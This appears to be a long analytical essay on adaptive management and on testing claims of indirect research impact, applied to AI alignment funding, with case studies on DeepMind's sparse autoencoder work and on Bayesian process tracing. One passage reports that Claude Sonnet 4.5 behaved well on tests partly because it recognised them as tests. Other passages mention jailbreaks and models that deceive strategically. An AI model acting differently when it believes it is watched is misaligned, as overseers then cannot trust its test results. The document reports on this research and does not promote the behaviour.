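Passive adaptive management can leave a manager unable to correct a wrong model. In 1985, water managers began releasing water into Everglades National Park in a more natural pattern, on the theory that unnatural flows had driven away wading birds. Walters and Holling point out that some of the birds might have moved to the Carolinas, or might have needed marshes at the edge of the system that farmers and builders had drained. If either explanation was right, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the experimental area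 would not show why.

Managers of sockeye salmon on Canada's Fraser River took the active approach. Some scientists thought a larger stock would be more productive, but nobody could prove it without letting the stock grow. Walters and Holling illustrate this kind of choice with a table of long-term values, in which the existing policy is worth 1:

| Policy | Current stock is best | Larger stock is best |
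|---|---|---|
| Keep the current stock | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let the stock grow as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the current stock is best, the experiment is worth 0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 whenever *p* is below two-thirds. So even a manager who thinks the current policy is probably right may do better on average by experimenting. This depends on how much the manager values future harvests, since heavily discounting them shrinks the 2.0.

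In Walters and Holling's calculations, the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because small experiments had a downside and taught little. They also warn that experiments on a single, unique system are often not worth the risk. A manager with ten similar lakes is much better off, because they can experiment on a few and compare them with the rest.

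Few people who use the term "adaptive management" seem to do all this. Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles on the subject, but only 61, describing 54 projects, claimed to put it into practice. Of these projects, 27 had quantitative results, and 13 compared the results with an underlying model. (The review's abstract instead describes the 13 as the projects with published monitoring data.) Few of the 13 claimed to use the active form. The method is probably somewhat more common than this, because the review would have missed managers who adapted without publishing, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting.

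Westgate and colleagues recommend passive adaptive management where more information would hardly improve the decision, and note that it is usually easier to carry out.

### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

Development scholars arrived at a similar method after watching governments adopt reforms that changed very little. In *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) argue that many governments change what their organizations look like rather than what they do, a pattern they call isomorphic mimicry. *Building PFM Capabilities in Africa*, by the budget reform network CABRI, gives examples from public finance. Governments introduce new systems but still pay wages late, and they adopt new purchasing procedures but textbooks and medicines still don't arrive on time. Donors can make this worse by giving money and legitimacy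 to governments that merely look reformed, which leaves officials with less reason to improve anything.

Problem-driven iterative adaptation has four principles, which Andrews and colleagues contrast with standard practice:

- Start from a problem that local people have chosen, instead of importing "best practice".
- Get those in authority to allow experiments and departures from the plan.
- Learn from quick feedback, without waiting for a final evaluation.
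- Involve many people, so that the solution is workable and keeps its support.

In CABRI's program, teams of officials spend eight months on a finance problem they have identified themselves. *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea* (2023) assessed this approach to finance reform in six African countries, using interviews, observation and a short survey. It found that the approach delivers results in the short term, but described the evidence as still in its infancy. A quick program is also more likely to produce short-term results than lasting ones. To show that officials had done more than mimic reform, an evaluator would have to check whether they were still paying wages on time several years later.

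Problem-driven iteration is faster than active adaptive management because it doesn't require rival models. But a team may find a fix that works without learning why, and then not know whether it will work elsewhere.

Mimicry is a risk in alignment research too. A developer can publish a safety framework and go on making release decisions as before. Researchers can also keep publishing papers that report better scores but don't help anyone do anything new.

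### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and came to worry that it had been doing something like this. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would match a concept the model uses.

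The team judged its progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the activations with a given number of latents. This resembles passive adaptive management, because the team was refining one approach using a measure that could improve even if the approach wasn't useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later showed that this measure can mislead. In artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

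In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's results on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, with classifiers that used a few latents. They had predicted that the latent-based classifiers would do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

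They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply. Some harmful-looking requests came with innocent instructions, such as counting the words. The main test used requests from different sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The prediction failed. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers with one latent did worse, although the best sometimes came close. Those with five or more nearly closed the gap on familiar data but did worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests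 the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

The latents did help the team find an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless requests. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison. That probably helped the linear probe, so the result slightly understates the value of autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such patterns with simpler methods.

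### The change of direction

Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone were not enough to justify a change, and they also cited failures on other tasks, known flaws in the autoencoders, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare them with. Some of this evidence is less independent than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

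The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. It said it might return to that research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. Those conditions are sensible but too vague for an outsider to tell when they have been met.

In late 2025 the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" on current models that tracks progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first. They aim to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. If an exploratory project has found no proxy task when its time runs out, they should extend it at most once.

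*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by shifting the model's activations along a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

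The new approach closely resembles problem-driven iteration because it uses specific problems, short trials and quick feedback. It also guards against mimicry, because a method has to help with something other than interpretability. The probing study was less successful as active adaptive management. The team made a prediction that could fail, which most projects in Westgate's review seem not to have done, but its failure had several possible explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, which would suggest a basic limit of the method, or the autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, which someone could fix.

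### Objections to the test and the new strategy

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the study didn't test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that perform better on unfamiliar data. He would have let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier could rely on. He also thought some of the negative results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of autoencoders.

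A member of the team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if they can't do it and linear probes can. Whatever the explanation, this is a good reason to spend less on autoencoders next year, but a weaker reason to give up on them, because that depends on whether the fault can be fixed.

Others objected to the new strategy itself. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic named Richard argued that requiring a theory of change and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He suggested that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

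The team's own post includes a case that supports Richard. In a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might well have ended the project. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so it has more to discover by chance.

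### When a cheap trial is worth the money

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and is choosing between two research agendas. Agenda A has a 50 percent chance of working and agenda B has an independent 40 percent chance. Each $1 million spent on an agenda that works produces one useful result, and money spent on one that doesn't produces nothing. Spending the full $10 million on A at once gives an expected 5 results.

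The foundation could instead spend $1 million on testing both agendas and put the remaining $9 million into the more promising one. If the trial always gave the right answer, the foundation would fail only when neither agenda worked, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The expected number of results would be 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, which is 1.3 more than without the trial, even after deducting its cost.

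Real trials make mistakes. If the trial judges each agenda correctly with probability *q*, the chance that the chosen agenda works is 0.2 + 0.6*q* − 0.1*q*²:

| Chance of a correct verdict on each agenda | Chance that the chosen agenda works | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 50% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 52% | 4.7 |
| 70% | 57% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 62% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 70% | 6.3 |

The trial is worth its cost only if each verdict is right more than two-thirds of the time. A very small trial can therefore be worse than none, as Walters and Holling found in fisheries. The example slightly understates the value of trials, because a foundation that learned neither agenda worked could spend the $9 million on something else.

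Even a perfect trial isn't worth running when the leading option is likely enough to work. If A had a 90 percent chance of working, funding it at once would give 9 results, while running the trial first would give 9 × 0.94 ≈ 8.5. Delay can also cancel the benefit of a perfect trial. In the original example, this happens if waiting makes the results about 21 percent less valuable, which it could easily do if developers released a new generation of models in the meantime.

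### Misleading signals and permanent mistakes

These figures assume that what works in the trial will also work later. For alignment research that is doubtful, since the systems people worry about most don't exist yet. Suppose a trial is right about today's models 80 percent of the time, but there is only a 70 percent chance that an agenda's success or failure today will match its success or failure on more capable systems. The chance of a correct verdict about those later systems is then

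0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

which is below two-thirds, so the foundation should skip the trial.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that success on a proxy task may not mean success at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that was deceiving people strategically. The team recommends regularly asking how a proxy task could differ from the real goal, and often waiting for better models when the available tasks are very poor. Waiting is reasonable for a research team with other work to do, but less so if developers may deploy the better models before anyone has finished studying them. A funder could check how well results on proxy tasks carry over by testing whether the methods that won on last year's models still win on this year's.

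Adaptive management also depends on managers getting another chance. A fishery can usually recover from one bad season, but testing a safeguard by giving a dangerous model access to real systems could cause the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. In the budget example, even a 1 percent chance of harm as bad as losing 130 useful results would cancel the benefit of a perfect trial. Such an average is also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the harm. Short trials are therefore much better suited to choosing between research agendas than to deciding whether to deploy a model.

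Mistakes about research agendas can be hard to reverse too, if a whole field makes them together. If Google DeepMind was wrong about sparse autoencoders, other groups can still show that, as long as someone funds them. But if a donor that supplies more than half of a field's money wrongly drops an agenda, there may be nobody left to discover the mistake. Such a donor has a good reason to keep funding at least one capable group that disagrees with the result of its trial.

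## Whether claims of indirect impact can be shown to be wrong

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction partly because a prediction failed. Critics of complexity-aware methods say that claims of indirect impact never fail like this, because an evaluator can reconcile them with any outcome. If the critics are right, a funder learns nothing from a favorable evaluation, since the evaluator could not have reached an unfavorable one.

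Their argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators may revise the theory of change after seeing the results.
2. They accept that many causes helped produce each result.
3. They allow effects to come late, so a missing effect may still be on its way.
4. They claim only that a project "contributed", and set no minimum for what counts.

A claim of indirect impact can be made to fit any history. Suppose a foundation pays for a paper on AI models that deceive their users. If a legislature soon requires developers to test for deception, the foundation can say the paper contributed. If the legislature takes ten years, the foundation can say that research takes time to influence policy. If the legislature never acts, the foundation can say the paper made a law more likely but an election prevented it.

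### Where the premises hold

The four premises apply to some methods much more than to others:

| Method | Theory revised afterwards | Many causes | Late effects | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Outcome harvesting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Realist evaluation | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Qualitative comparative analysis | Partly | Yes | No | No |
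| Causal loop diagrams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developmental evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear chain to an averted catastrophe | No | No | Yes | No |

Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting start from a change that has already happened, so evaluators can't excuse a missing effect by calling it late. In qualitative comparative analysis, a condition either belongs to a combination of conditions linked to the outcome or doesn't, although evaluators can still recode cases that don't fit. The complaint that claims of indirect impact can't be shown to be wrong is strongest against causal loop diagrams and developmental evaluation, because a modeler can always add a delay and a team can always change its goal. Even with these methods, evaluators can show that a prediction was wrong if it came from a simulation with fixed formulas or was dated and recorded in a decision log.

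The second premise by itself does little to stop a claim from being shown to be wrong. Investigators of Mackie's house fire could accept that it had several causes and still discover that there was no short circuit. Accepting many causes makes a claim hard to refute only when the evaluator doesn't specify what the claimed cause did.

Going back to a linear model doesn't make the final claim, that the research reduced catastrophic risk, any easier to test. In a linear model, the funder fixes the theory at the start and every step has to succeed. The early links are easy to refute, for example if no paper appears or no developer uses the technique. But years without a catastrophe are hardly evidence for the last link, and even a catastrophe would not settle the matter, because a defender could reply that it would have come sooner or been worse without the research.

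### Process tracing and its four tests

The main reply to the critics is process tracing, in which an evaluator works out what evidence each step of an explanation should have left and then looks for it. *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) describes a version in which the evaluator first writes a detailed account of who did what and why others responded as they did. The account covers only the few episodes where the project had to overcome an obstacle. For each episode, the evaluator lists evidence that investigators "need to find" if the account is true, and evidence that they would "love to find" because hardly anything else could explain it.

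White and Phillips (2012), who reviewed methods for evaluations with too few cases for statistics, recommend four tests from the political scientist Andrew Bennett. The examples here concern the invented paper on deceptive models and a clause that requires testing for deception:

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The bill's sponsor had spoken about deceptive models |
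| Hoop | Still possible | Nearly ruled out | The paper was available before anyone drafted the clause |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supported | Somewhat weakened | The clause repeats the paper's unusual wording |
| Doubly decisive | Strongly supported, and rivals ruled out | Nearly ruled out | A complete drafting file names the source of every provision |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare. Most evaluations depend on a few hoops, an occasional smoking gun and a lot of straw.

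Beach and Raimondo illustrate the method with an evaluation of whether a World Bank report influenced economic reforms in an unnamed middle-income country. The evaluators needed to find some overlap between the report and the reforms. They would have loved to find the Bank's particular wording in the reform document, provided the Bank had used it first and nobody else had proposed anything similar.

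Early evidence suggested that a domestic think tank had mattered more than the Bank. The evaluators then compared successive drafts. Ideas missing from the think tank's earlier publications appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report, and later in the think tank's own work. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had also worked through the think tank. They also found that the head of state had cited the Bank in a speech, which they had not expected in a country sensitive about outside interference. They judged that the Bank had "very probably" influenced the reforms.

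The comparison of drafts is good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The rest of the evidence is weaker because the evaluators could not interview the national officials involved, and the think tank sent only a brief written reply. The evaluators had also chosen the case as a likely success, and they belonged to the World Bank's own evaluation group.

Process tracing doesn't remove the first premise either. Beach and Raimondo tell evaluators to continue fieldwork until they can confirm each key episode to some degree, and to revise the theory and test it again if the evidence goes against it. The revised theory may be that the project didn't work, but an evaluator who took the instruction literally would stop only after confirming some theory. Deciding in advance when to end the search would prevent this.

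### Putting probabilities on the evidence

Evaluators can make these tests more exact with contribution tracing, which combines process tracing with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) illustrates the method with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In an account published by the Swedish aid-analysis group EBA (2021), Befani writes that she began the method by reworking an earlier process-tracing evaluation from Oxfam. She later applied it to an evaluation of policy influence at the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organization.

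Let *p* be the probability of the claim before the evaluator looks for a piece of evidence, *t* the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true, and *f* the probability of finding it if the claim is false. If the evaluator finds it, the new probability is

*p*·*t* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 0.30 probability that the paper influenced the clause. Distinctive shared wording has a probability of 0.40 if the claim is true, since drafters usually rewrite what they borrow, and 0.05 if it is false. Finding the wording raises the claim to

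0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77.

Now start again at 0.30 and ask whether the drafters knew the paper. The probability that they did is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false, because many people in the field had read it anyway. If they didn't know it, the evaluator uses the probabilities of that result, 0.05 and 0.50, and the claim falls to

0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.015 / 0.365 ≈ 0.04.

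The four possible results are:

| Evidence | Claim if found | Claim if not found |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive shared wording | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Drafters knew the paper | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The wording is a smoking-gun test, which strongly supports the claim if passed, and the drafters' knowledge is a hoop test, which strongly undermines the claim if failed. A few interviews can lower the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.04, so evidence can count against it.

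Sources disagree about whether failing a smoking-gun test weakens a claim. Such a test looks for evidence that would strongly support the claim but that the claim doesn't require. In Beach and Raimondo's scheme, failing to find this evidence does nothing to disconfirm the claim. White and Phillips, following Bennett, hold that it does weaken the claim, and probability theory supports them. If finding something would make a claim more likely, not finding it must make the claim less likely, though often only a little.

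An evaluator who runs many smoking-gun tests may find a match by chance. Suppose the evaluator searches a law for ten independent phrases from a research paper, each with a 0.05 chance of appearing even if the paper had no influence. If the paper had no influence, there is still about a 40 percent chance that at least one phrase will appear. An evaluator who reports only the match will make a false claim of influence look strong.

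A probability of 0.77 doesn't mean that the paper deserves 77 percent of the credit. Even if the paper almost certainly influenced the clause, it might have changed only one unimportant word. Befani and Mayne explain in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that their similar procedure is meant to increase confidence that a project had an impact, not to measure the impact. The calculation therefore doesn't test the fourth premise, and the evaluator still has to state a minimum contribution in the claim itself.

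### Why two evaluators may disagree

Nobody can look up the probabilities in this example. If the shared phrase was already common among AI researchers, the probability of finding it even if the claim were false might be 0.30 instead of 0.05, and finding it would raise the claim's probability only from 0.30 to 0.36. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original figures for the phrase, someone who started at 0.10 would end at 0.47, and someone who started at 0.50 would end at 0.89.

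An evaluator can investigate some of these numbers. Searching earlier papers, bills and briefings would show how common the phrase was before the paper appeared, and might reveal that the paper and the clause both copied an older text. It is harder to estimate how often drafters would have known about a paper that didn't influence them.

The probabilities also depend on how the paper is supposed to have influenced the drafters. The 0.95 is reasonable if the claim is that they took their idea straight from the paper. But Weiss argued that research often reaches officials as general ideas whose source they don't know. If the claim is only that the paper helped create a climate of concern, the drafters may be hardly more likely to know the paper when the claim is true than when it is false, perhaps 0.55 against 0.50. Discovering that they had never heard of it would then lower the probability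 of the claim only from 0.30 to 0.28. The critics complain that vague claims like this survive because they predict almost nothing. Some real influence is probably of this kind, though, and process tracing will miss much of it.

Suppose the evaluator finds the shared wording but also learns that the drafters had never heard of the paper. The evaluator could reasonably revise the claim to say that an advocacy group copied the wording into a briefing that the drafters used. But the two facts that prompted this revision can't also be used to test it. The evaluator should look for a briefing that contains the phrase and was written after the paper and before the clause. If the group's files contain every briefing it sent and none has the phrase, the revised claim is probably wrong.

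Evaluators can also become overconfident by treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose the government also publishes an explanatory note on the clause that contains the same phrase. Counting the note as a second independent smoking gun would raise confidence in the claim from 0.77 to 0.96. But if whoever wrote the note copied the phrase from the clause, it would have appeared there whether or not the paper had any influence, so confidence should stay at 0.77. For each new piece of evidence, the evaluator has to ask how likely it was given everything already found. Beach and Raimondo make the same point about two colleagues who give matching accounts, since they may have agreed on their answers beforehand.

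Weak evidence can add up when it is independent. Five independent clues, each twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.93.

In a briefing for IIED, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues describe the combination of process tracing and Bayesian updating as transparent and replicable. It is transparent because a reader who rejects the 0.05 estimate can substitute another figure, but it is replicable only if other evaluators choose similar inputs. A sensible precaution is to have three people write down their estimates separately before the search for evidence and to report the full range of results.

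Beach and Raimondo advise against using numbers in final reports unless evaluators can meaningfully quantify the probabilities. They prefer phrases such as "very probably", which they equate with 80 percent. Words are less likely to suggest false precision, but they can hide disagreement, since two evaluators may both write "probably" after making very different assumptions about the same phrase.

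### Biased witnesses and evaluators

Much of the evidence in these evaluations comes from interviews. White and Phillips warn that people tend to overstate what a project did, even when they are trying to be honest. They describe several biases:

- **Courtesy.** People tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. A study of cookstoves in Ghana found no change in people's exposure to harmful fumes, but users reported better health. Their training had emphasized the health benefits.
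- **Attribution to individuals.** People credit a change to particular persons or organizations more readily than to circumstances.
- **Self-serving explanation.** The World Bank credited its lending programs when a country's economy improved, and usually blamed the government when it didn't.
- **Self-importance.** People overestimate their own part in events. White and Phillips cite research which found that domestic politics usually drives policy change, so they distrust accounts that give outsiders the central role.

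Evaluators have biases too. They may want another contract or have made friends with the staff, and they trust people who resemble them. In one experiment, people watched a video of a discussion between two speakers that showed only one of them, and most thought that speaker had played the more important role. An evaluator who interviews six researchers and one legislative aide will probably overestimate how much the researchers mattered.

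Together these biases can make a false theory of change look true. Records show that the foundation funded the paper, the researchers published it and the law passed. The researchers then say that the paper helped. White and Phillips point out that the causal chain will appear to be confirmed, although all of this could happen even if no one drafting the law had opened the paper.

Their evidence doesn't show how large the resulting errors are, since much of it comes from psychology experiments and individual examples. But contribution tracing can account for a biased witness. If a paper's author would claim influence with probability 0.90 when the claim is true and 0.70 when it is false, the author's testimony raises the probability that the claim is true only from 0.30 to 0.36. A legislator who opposed the clause isn't necessarily a better witness, because opponents of a law may want to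 blame it on outside researchers.

White and Phillips recommend planning whom to interview before starting, having several people take notes, comparing different kinds of sources and drawing up a careful chronology. They consider it nearly useless to ask a program's beneficiaries directly what caused a change. It is more useful to ask a drafter which documents they had at hand at the time.

### What the current standards require

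A rubric is a simpler way to judge evidence than a calculation. In *Quality of Evidence Rubrics for Single Cases*, Aston and Apgar (2023) rate evidence from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: plausibility, uniqueness, triangulation (agreement among sources), transparency, independence, representation of the people affected, transferability to other settings, and ethics. They think level 3 is a reasonable aim in most cases.

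Level 3 is too low on at least two criteria for refuting a claim about impact. On uniqueness, it means that the evidence fits the claim and its denial equally well, so such evidence would leave the claim about the paper at 0.30. On independence, it means that nobody knows how biased the sources are. Aston and Apgar suggest that uniqueness may deserve more weight than plausibility, but they leave the weighting to users. A funder that wants to learn whether a claim is true should require level 4 on uniqueness, where other explanations are unlikely.

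Writing for philanthropic foundations, Apgar and Aston (2025) ask in *How do we define and support quality and rigor in Causal Pathways* what makes an evaluation "good enough". They propose that a foundation first define what it values, then derive principles from those values and apply them throughout the evaluation, including the final assessment of the evidence. This lets a foundation set a higher standard for a $10 million decision than for a small one. However, a foundation that values good relations with its grantees may choose a standard that hardly any claim fails, so it should at least publish the standard before the evaluation begins.

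Beach and Raimondo also let the threshold depend on the purpose. A simple theory with lighter evidence may be enough to conclude that a claim is "more likely than not" to be true, but a firmer conclusion usually takes several rounds of research.

### How often evaluators find no contribution

The critics' complaint would be much weaker if evaluators using these methods regularly concluded that a project had made no difference. There is no well-known count of such conclusions. Nielsen and Lemire list the main findings of 43 publications on contribution analysis, but most entries concern whether the method was useful, not whether the project studied had contributed to anything.

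A low rate of negative verdicts could have causes other than biased methods. The plausibility check at the start of contribution analysis removes some of the weakest cases. Funders may also commission these evaluations mainly for projects that seem to have worked, and the World Bank's evaluators chose their case that way. A count of verdicts would be much more useful if it included abandoned and unpublished evaluations.

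Funders could measure how often evaluators give false credit by mixing decoys with real cases. A foundation could, for example, hide the papers' dates and include 20 that could not have influenced a law because they appeared after its text was final. If the evaluators credit none of the 20, the foundation could be 95 percent confident that the rate of false credit for such papers is below about 14 percent. If they credit twelve, it should give little weight to their other verdicts. The test is somewhat unfair, because dates are among the best evidence evaluators have, and experts may recognize the papers anyway. But it would at least replace a guess like 0.05 with an observed rate.

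### A checklist for a refutable claim

Before anyone collects evidence, an evaluator can make a claim of indirect impact easier to refute in eight steps:

1. Name who changed, what they did and when.
2. Describe the route from the project to the change, including any intermediaries.
3. State the minimum contribution, such as a provision that would have been missing or at least a year later.
4. Name the most serious rival explanations and the traces each would have left.
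5. List the evidence that must exist if the claim is true and the evidence that hardly anything else could explain, with probabilities or a rough ranking.
6. Have someone outside the project choose the witnesses.
7. Set the date when the search will end and the findings that will count as "no contribution".
8. Keep every version of the theory, and test each revision on evidence that did not suggest it.

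"The paper helped shape the debate on deceptive AI" fails almost every item. A better claim would be "The paper reached the bill's drafters through a committee hearing in March, and without the paper the bill would have passed in June with no requirement to test for deception." If a February draft already included the requirement, the claim is wrong.
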